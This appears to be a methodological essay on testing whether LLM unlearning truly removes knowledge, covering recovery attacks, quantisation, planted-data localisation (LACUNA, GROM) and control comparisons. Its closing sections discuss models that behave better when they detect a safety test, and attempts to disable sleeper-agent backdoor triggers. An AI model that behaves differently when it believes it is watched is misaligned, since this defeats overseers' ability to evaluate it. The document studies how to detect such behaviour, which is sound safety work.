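1. Take a set of facts that unlearning should have removed, and divide it into two parts.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on one part.
3. Test it on the other part, which must contain facts that nobody could guess from the first.

If the model recovers facts from the second part, they must still have been in its weights. One dataset in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* pairs random names with random birth years, so learning one person's birth year doesn't help the model guess another's. The researchers train these pairs into the model before trying to remove them. The logic is the same as testing a probe on subjects that were not in its training set.

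Deeb and Roger's attack restored accuracy to 88% of its level before unlearning. The unlearning methods they compared included RMU and gradient difference, which trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget while still doing well on the data it should keep. A third method trained the model on every wrong answer to each multiple-choice question.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) connects the poor results to Deeb and Roger letting unlearning worsen the model's loss on retained data by 5%. If part of the apparent forgetting is general damage, further training may repair that damage and bring the facts back. The paper also finds that unlearning disrupts facts that only superficially resemble the target. Many methods try to fix such side effects by training on data to keep, but this takes much longer than causing the damage, so it's better to avoid changing shared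 components.

For real facts, the retraining test needs its own control, because fine-tuning might raise accuracy by teaching the model the question format or which answers are common. Researchers should therefore also run the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the facts. If that model improves equally, the gain isn't evidence of hidden knowledge.

*probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* makes a related comparison by fine-tuning both unlearned models and the original Llama model on unrelated data. It also tests whether unlearned models still have the knowledge but refuse to answer, by removing the direction in activation space that controls refusals. As controls, it removes one matched direction and several random ones, which shows how much removing any direction changes the score.

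### An edit can survive rounding and still only hide the answer

Another test is to quantise the edited model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This rounds the weights and can erase very small changes. If unlearning suppressed an answer through many tiny changes, the answer may come back.

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, ran this test on models that had memorised the Harry Potter books. These are scores for verbatim memorisation, where lower means that the model reproduces less of the text:

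| Model | Full precision | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 94.5 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Unlearned with SimNPO | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| Unlearned with GROM | 2.4 | 2.9 |

SimNPO had clearly hidden much of the text. Batorski and colleagues conclude that their own method, GROM, removes the content, but the way it works gives us reason to doubt this.

GROM adds a matrix $P$ to the output weights of one or more MLPs. Let $X_f$ contain the inputs to those weights at tokens the model should forget, and let $X_r$ contain the inputs at tokens it should keep. $D$ is the change that the edit should make to the outputs at the tokens to forget. GROM calculates directly the $P$ that minimises

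$$\frac{w_r}{r}\lVert P X_r\rVert^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\lVert P X_f - D\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert P\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the numbers of tokens of each kind, and $w_r$, $w_f$ and $\mu$ set how much each goal matters. The first term protects outputs on text to keep, the second produces the desired change on text to forget, and the third keeps the edit small.

For memorised text, $D$ pushes each output away from the next token of that text, which lowers the token's logit. As with ROME, this calculation does not locate the weights that hold the text. A large enough edit will survive rounding even if other weights still hold the text. Passing the quantisation test is therefore weak evidence of removal, although failing it is good evidence that knowledge remained.

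For hazardous knowledge about biology, $D$ is the same random direction for every token. This makes the layer's output meaningless on hazardous prompts, which is close to what RMU does. The edit lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 73% to 29% (guessing gives 25%) and accuracy on general knowledge from 65% to 55%. The quantisation test above used the other kind of edit, so we can't tell from it whether this knowledge would return.

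Each of these tests can show that knowledge remains but not that it's gone, because a failed attempt at recovery may mean only that the attacker used the wrong prompts or too little training. Researchers would learn more from a failure if the same attack succeeded on a model in which they had deliberately hidden similar facts.

### Planting personal data in known weights

Recovery tests don't show whether an edit reached the right weights, because nobody knows where a model stores facts from ordinary training. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by planting invented people's personal data in chosen individual weights, then using that data to test unlearning. Chang and colleagues had earlier planted definitions in chosen neurons to test localisation methods.

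They built their models in four steps:

1. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. Each group got its own random 5% of the weights in a model with 1 billion parameters and another with 7 billion. They left out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers.
2. They continued training on a mixture of ordinary text and material about these people. Ordinary text could change every weight, but material about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.
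3. They trained the last two layers on 150 of the people so that the models would answer questions in the required format.
4. They tested four kinds of data: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each kind, they kept 200 people whose data the model could reproduce, and assigned half to be forgotten and half to be retained.

The people to forget came from three groups and the people to retain came from three others, so the two kinds of data went into different weights. The 5% share was the smallest that worked, since neither model memorised enough with 1% or 2%.

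To measure localisation precision, Boglioni and colleagues gave each weight $i$ a score $s_i$ for how strongly unlearning had targeted it. If $F$ is the set of weights assigned to the data to forget, precision is

$$P(s_i > s_j \mid i \in F,\ j \notin F),$$

with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every targeted weight was in the right set, and 0.5 means that unlearning didn't favour the right weights at all. They tried several ways of calculating $s_i$. Some used the size of the change, others checked whether it reversed the change made when the data went in, and others compared it with the change in a model without data confined to those weights. They then reported whichever gave the method its highest precision.

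They compared three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes MLP output weights in selected layers. MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the data to forget and the data to retain call for different changes, and edits only those. SimNPO trains the model with the data to forget as negative examples, without selecting any weights in advance. A fourth method, OracleGrad, is an oracle: it receives the list of correct weights and applies gradient difference to those alone. These are the results for email addresses, with the smaller model first:

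| Method | Tokens to forget that the model still predicts | Tokens to retain that it still predicts | Change in general knowledge, in points | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63% / 37% | 59% / 69% | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 37% / 2% | 98% / 100% | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 18% / 10% | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 2% / 2% | 100% / 100% | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

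None of the three existing methods did much better than chance at changing the right weights. Even so, SimNPO made the smaller model forget most of the email addresses, and MemFlex made the larger one forget nearly all of them. A researcher who checked only the larger model's answers could easily have concluded that MemFlex had found where it stored the addresses.

Even SimNPO's slight advantage over 0.5 may not be specific to the data to forget. Boglioni and colleagues also calculated its precision for all the weights that held planted data, including those for data to retain. In the smaller model this was 0.519, higher than the 0.515 for the data to forget. About 18% of the weights outside $F$ held data to retain. If SimNPO had changed these as much as the weights in $F$, we would expect a precision for $F$ of

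$$0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.82 \times 0.519 \approx 0.516.$$

SimNPO apparently changed the weights that held personal data slightly more than it changed other weights, but without distinguishing the people to forget from the people to retain.

The apparent damage to other knowledge also depends on how it is measured. SimNPO kept all the data it was meant to retain, but in the larger model it lowered general knowledge scores by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of data. After MemFlex, the smaller model still correctly predicted 98% of the tokens it was meant to retain, but the probability of the right answers was only 1.7%, compared with 99.9% after the oracle's edit. The right tokens evidently still ranked first, but by a much smaller margin.

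Even these measures can't rule out damage to other data of the same kind as the forgotten data. Boglioni and colleagues always used different kinds of data for forgetting and retaining, because some methods did badly when both were of the same kind. An edit that suppressed every email address would therefore look specific if the model could still produce phone numbers. To detect this, one would have to check whether the model can still produce other people's email addresses.

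### Did the right weights make the oracle more robust?

Boglioni and colleagues then attacked the edited models. They repeated the training from step 3 on a separate set of people whose data the model had memorised. They prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people whose data it was meant to forget had their data revealed at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer and the oracle leaked the fewest.

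They take this as evidence that precise edits erase knowledge instead of hiding it. However, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, even though its precision was barely above chance. Changing the right weights therefore doesn't seem necessary for resisting this particular attack. At least in the larger model, SimNPO may have resisted it partly by causing more general damage.

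The oracle differs from the other methods in how it trains as well as in which weights it changes. A fairer test of location would apply the oracle's training to random sets of the same number of weights, and to the weights for the data to retain. If those edits removed as much knowledge and made it equally hard to recover, the oracle's success would have little to do with location. Wang and Veitch's results suggest that this is a serious possibility, since random attention heads often did as well as the selected ones.

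*LACUNA* also provides little evidence about whether a method finds the right layer or neuron. The planted data occupy a random 5% of the weights throughout the model, so every large component contains about the same share. A method that selects whole MLPs therefore can't raise its precision by picking a better one. Boglioni and colleagues found no improvement in precision when they measured AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the components each method edited. But ordinary training might concentrate a fact in certain layers, in which case selecting layers could help more than it does here.

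### Can localisation guide a real edit?

Careful localisation should let an edit remove more of the target and damage less of everything else. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, conclude that editing features in a model's weights is a more precise and reliable way to remove knowledge of a concept. The oracle's results also favour precise edits, with the reservations above. In a real model, though, researchers have to find the weights to edit themselves.

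GROM shows how easily a sensible choice of location can turn out not to matter. Batorski and colleagues chose to edit MLPs because earlier work had associated them with storing facts. They selected layers by direct logit attribution, scoring each layer $\ell$ by

$$S_\ell = F_\ell - R_\ell.$$

$F_\ell$ is how much the layer adds on average to the correct next token in text the model should forget, with more weight on tokens that are distinctive of that text. $R_\ell$ is the same average, unweighted, for text the model should keep. Subtracting $R_\ell$ from $F_\ell$ removes a layer's general tendency to raise correct tokens, but not a tendency to raise the distinctive tokens whatever the subject. For example, a layer that adds to "Hogwarts" in any story about a school would get a high score on Harry Potter, even if it stored nothing from the books.

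They also tried editing other weights. These are the overall scores for forgetting and usefulness combined, on two sets of invented authors, a set of news articles and the hazardous biology questions:

| Edited weights | 5% of authors | 10% of authors | News articles | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.790 | 0.747 | 55.5 | 0.63 |
| Attention output | 0.793 | 0.706 | 52.0 | 0.62 |
| Attention values | 0.79 | 0.52 | 44.3 | 0.48 |

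The MLP was the best choice overall, but attention output did about as well on two of the four tests. If success required changing the weights that hold the facts, we would expect a larger gap, unless attention holds the facts equally well. Batorski and colleagues explain more simply why attention and MLP outputs work best. Both add directly to the residual stream, so an edit there has a predictable effect. This would make them easy to control whether or not they store knowledge.

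This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing barely predicts where an edit will work. For unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues cite similar evidence from Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that success isn't causally related to changing the parameters that localisation methods select. An unlearning study should therefore make equally strong edits to random layers or parameters of the same type, and test for recovery each time. If recovery is just as hard after the random edits, localisation added nothing.

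Even a correct map may go out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked which components mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. At each step they measured the causal effect $I_e$ of every connection $e$ between components, and added up how much these effects had changed since the start:

$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_e \left| I_e(\theta_0) - I_e(\theta_t) \right|,$$

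where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_t$ are the model's weights before training and at step $t$. The important components changed considerably, even for tasks that the model already did well. If developers locate a skill first and then freeze everything else during training, they may freeze components that the model would have come to use.

The changes were much larger in attention than in MLPs. Chen and colleagues argue that localisation seems to work in knowledge editing and unlearning because both mostly involve MLPs, which stay relatively stable. Their results are therefore less of a problem for editing facts than for editing skills.

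Part of the apparent movement could also come from the search. Chen and colleagues found that different samples of data gave less consistent results for attention than for MLPs. Searching the same unchanged model twice, with different samples, would therefore also find attention components some distance apart. Subtracting that distance would show how much the components moved during training.

Developers can avoid searching for knowledge by deciding in advance where it will go. Boglioni and colleagues recommend this for sensitive data, since knowledge in an ordinary model may not be very localised. Anthropic has described an experimental method called GRAM, intended as an off switch for dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic has not tested GRAM on a frontier-size model or applied it to its Claude models, and has measured its effect only on next-token prediction.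 Some dual-use abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Researchers still need the comparison with other uses of the same component, because switching it off will damage any general knowledge that ended up there.

### Suppressing a model's belief that it is being tested

Some safety interventions target a contextual fact instead of a parametric one. A prompt can contain signs that it's part of a safety test, such as an unrealistic company or an overly convenient chance to cheat. A model that detects these signs may behave better than it would in normal use. An auditor could look for the direction in activation space that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

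If it does, the auditor may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. But suppressing the direction could also weaken the model's tendency to refuse, or make it worse at following instructions in general. To tell these apart, the auditor needs pairs of prompts that set the same task, one with signs of a test and one without. The rates of bad behaviour might look like this (the numbers are invented):

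| | Signs of a test | No signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2% | 10% |
| Suppression that removes only the belief | 10% | 10% |
| Suppression that shifts behaviour in general | 10% | 18% |

Both kinds of suppression raise bad behaviour by 8 points in prompts with signs of a test, so only prompts without those signs distinguish them. There, one kind has no effect and the other again adds 8 points, so the effect specific to the belief is 8 − 0 = 8 points for the first and 8 − 8 = 0 for the second. The auditor should subtract the same vector from both sets of prompts, because removing only the component along the direction could be a much smaller edit when there are no signs of a test. As a further check, the auditor can add the vector to the prompts without those signs. If the vector represents the belief, bad behaviour there should fall towards 2%.

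Random directions of the same size are a useful minimum control. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used them in an attempt to switch off the hidden triggers of 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team built one direction from the questions researchers had used to make a simple probe for sleeper agents, but pushing the models along it worked no better than pushing them along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

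The sleeper-agent probe had been very accurate, so a direction that is good for detection can be useless for control. The same may be true of a direction that accurately separates tests from ordinary use. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. An auditor who suppresses a model's belief that it is being tested should therefore read what the model writes, to check that apparent bad behaviour isn't just confusion.

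Suppressing a direction can have a larger effect than suppressing random ones even if the direction doesn't represent the model's belief that it is being tested. Test prompts often involve fictional settings and ethical dilemmas, so a direction fitted to them may mostly capture fiction or danger. Shuffling the labels "test" and "not a test" and repeating the fit, as Eftekharizadeh did with hints, would check whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. But it won't rule out a confound that always accompanies the real label. If every test prompt is fictional and every other prompt is realistic, the direction fitted to the real labels will have a larger effect than the one fitted to shuffled labels, even if it represents only fiction. The auditor therefore also needs fictional prompts that aren't tests and realistic prompts that are, to check whether the effect of suppression depends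 on the test rather than the fiction.
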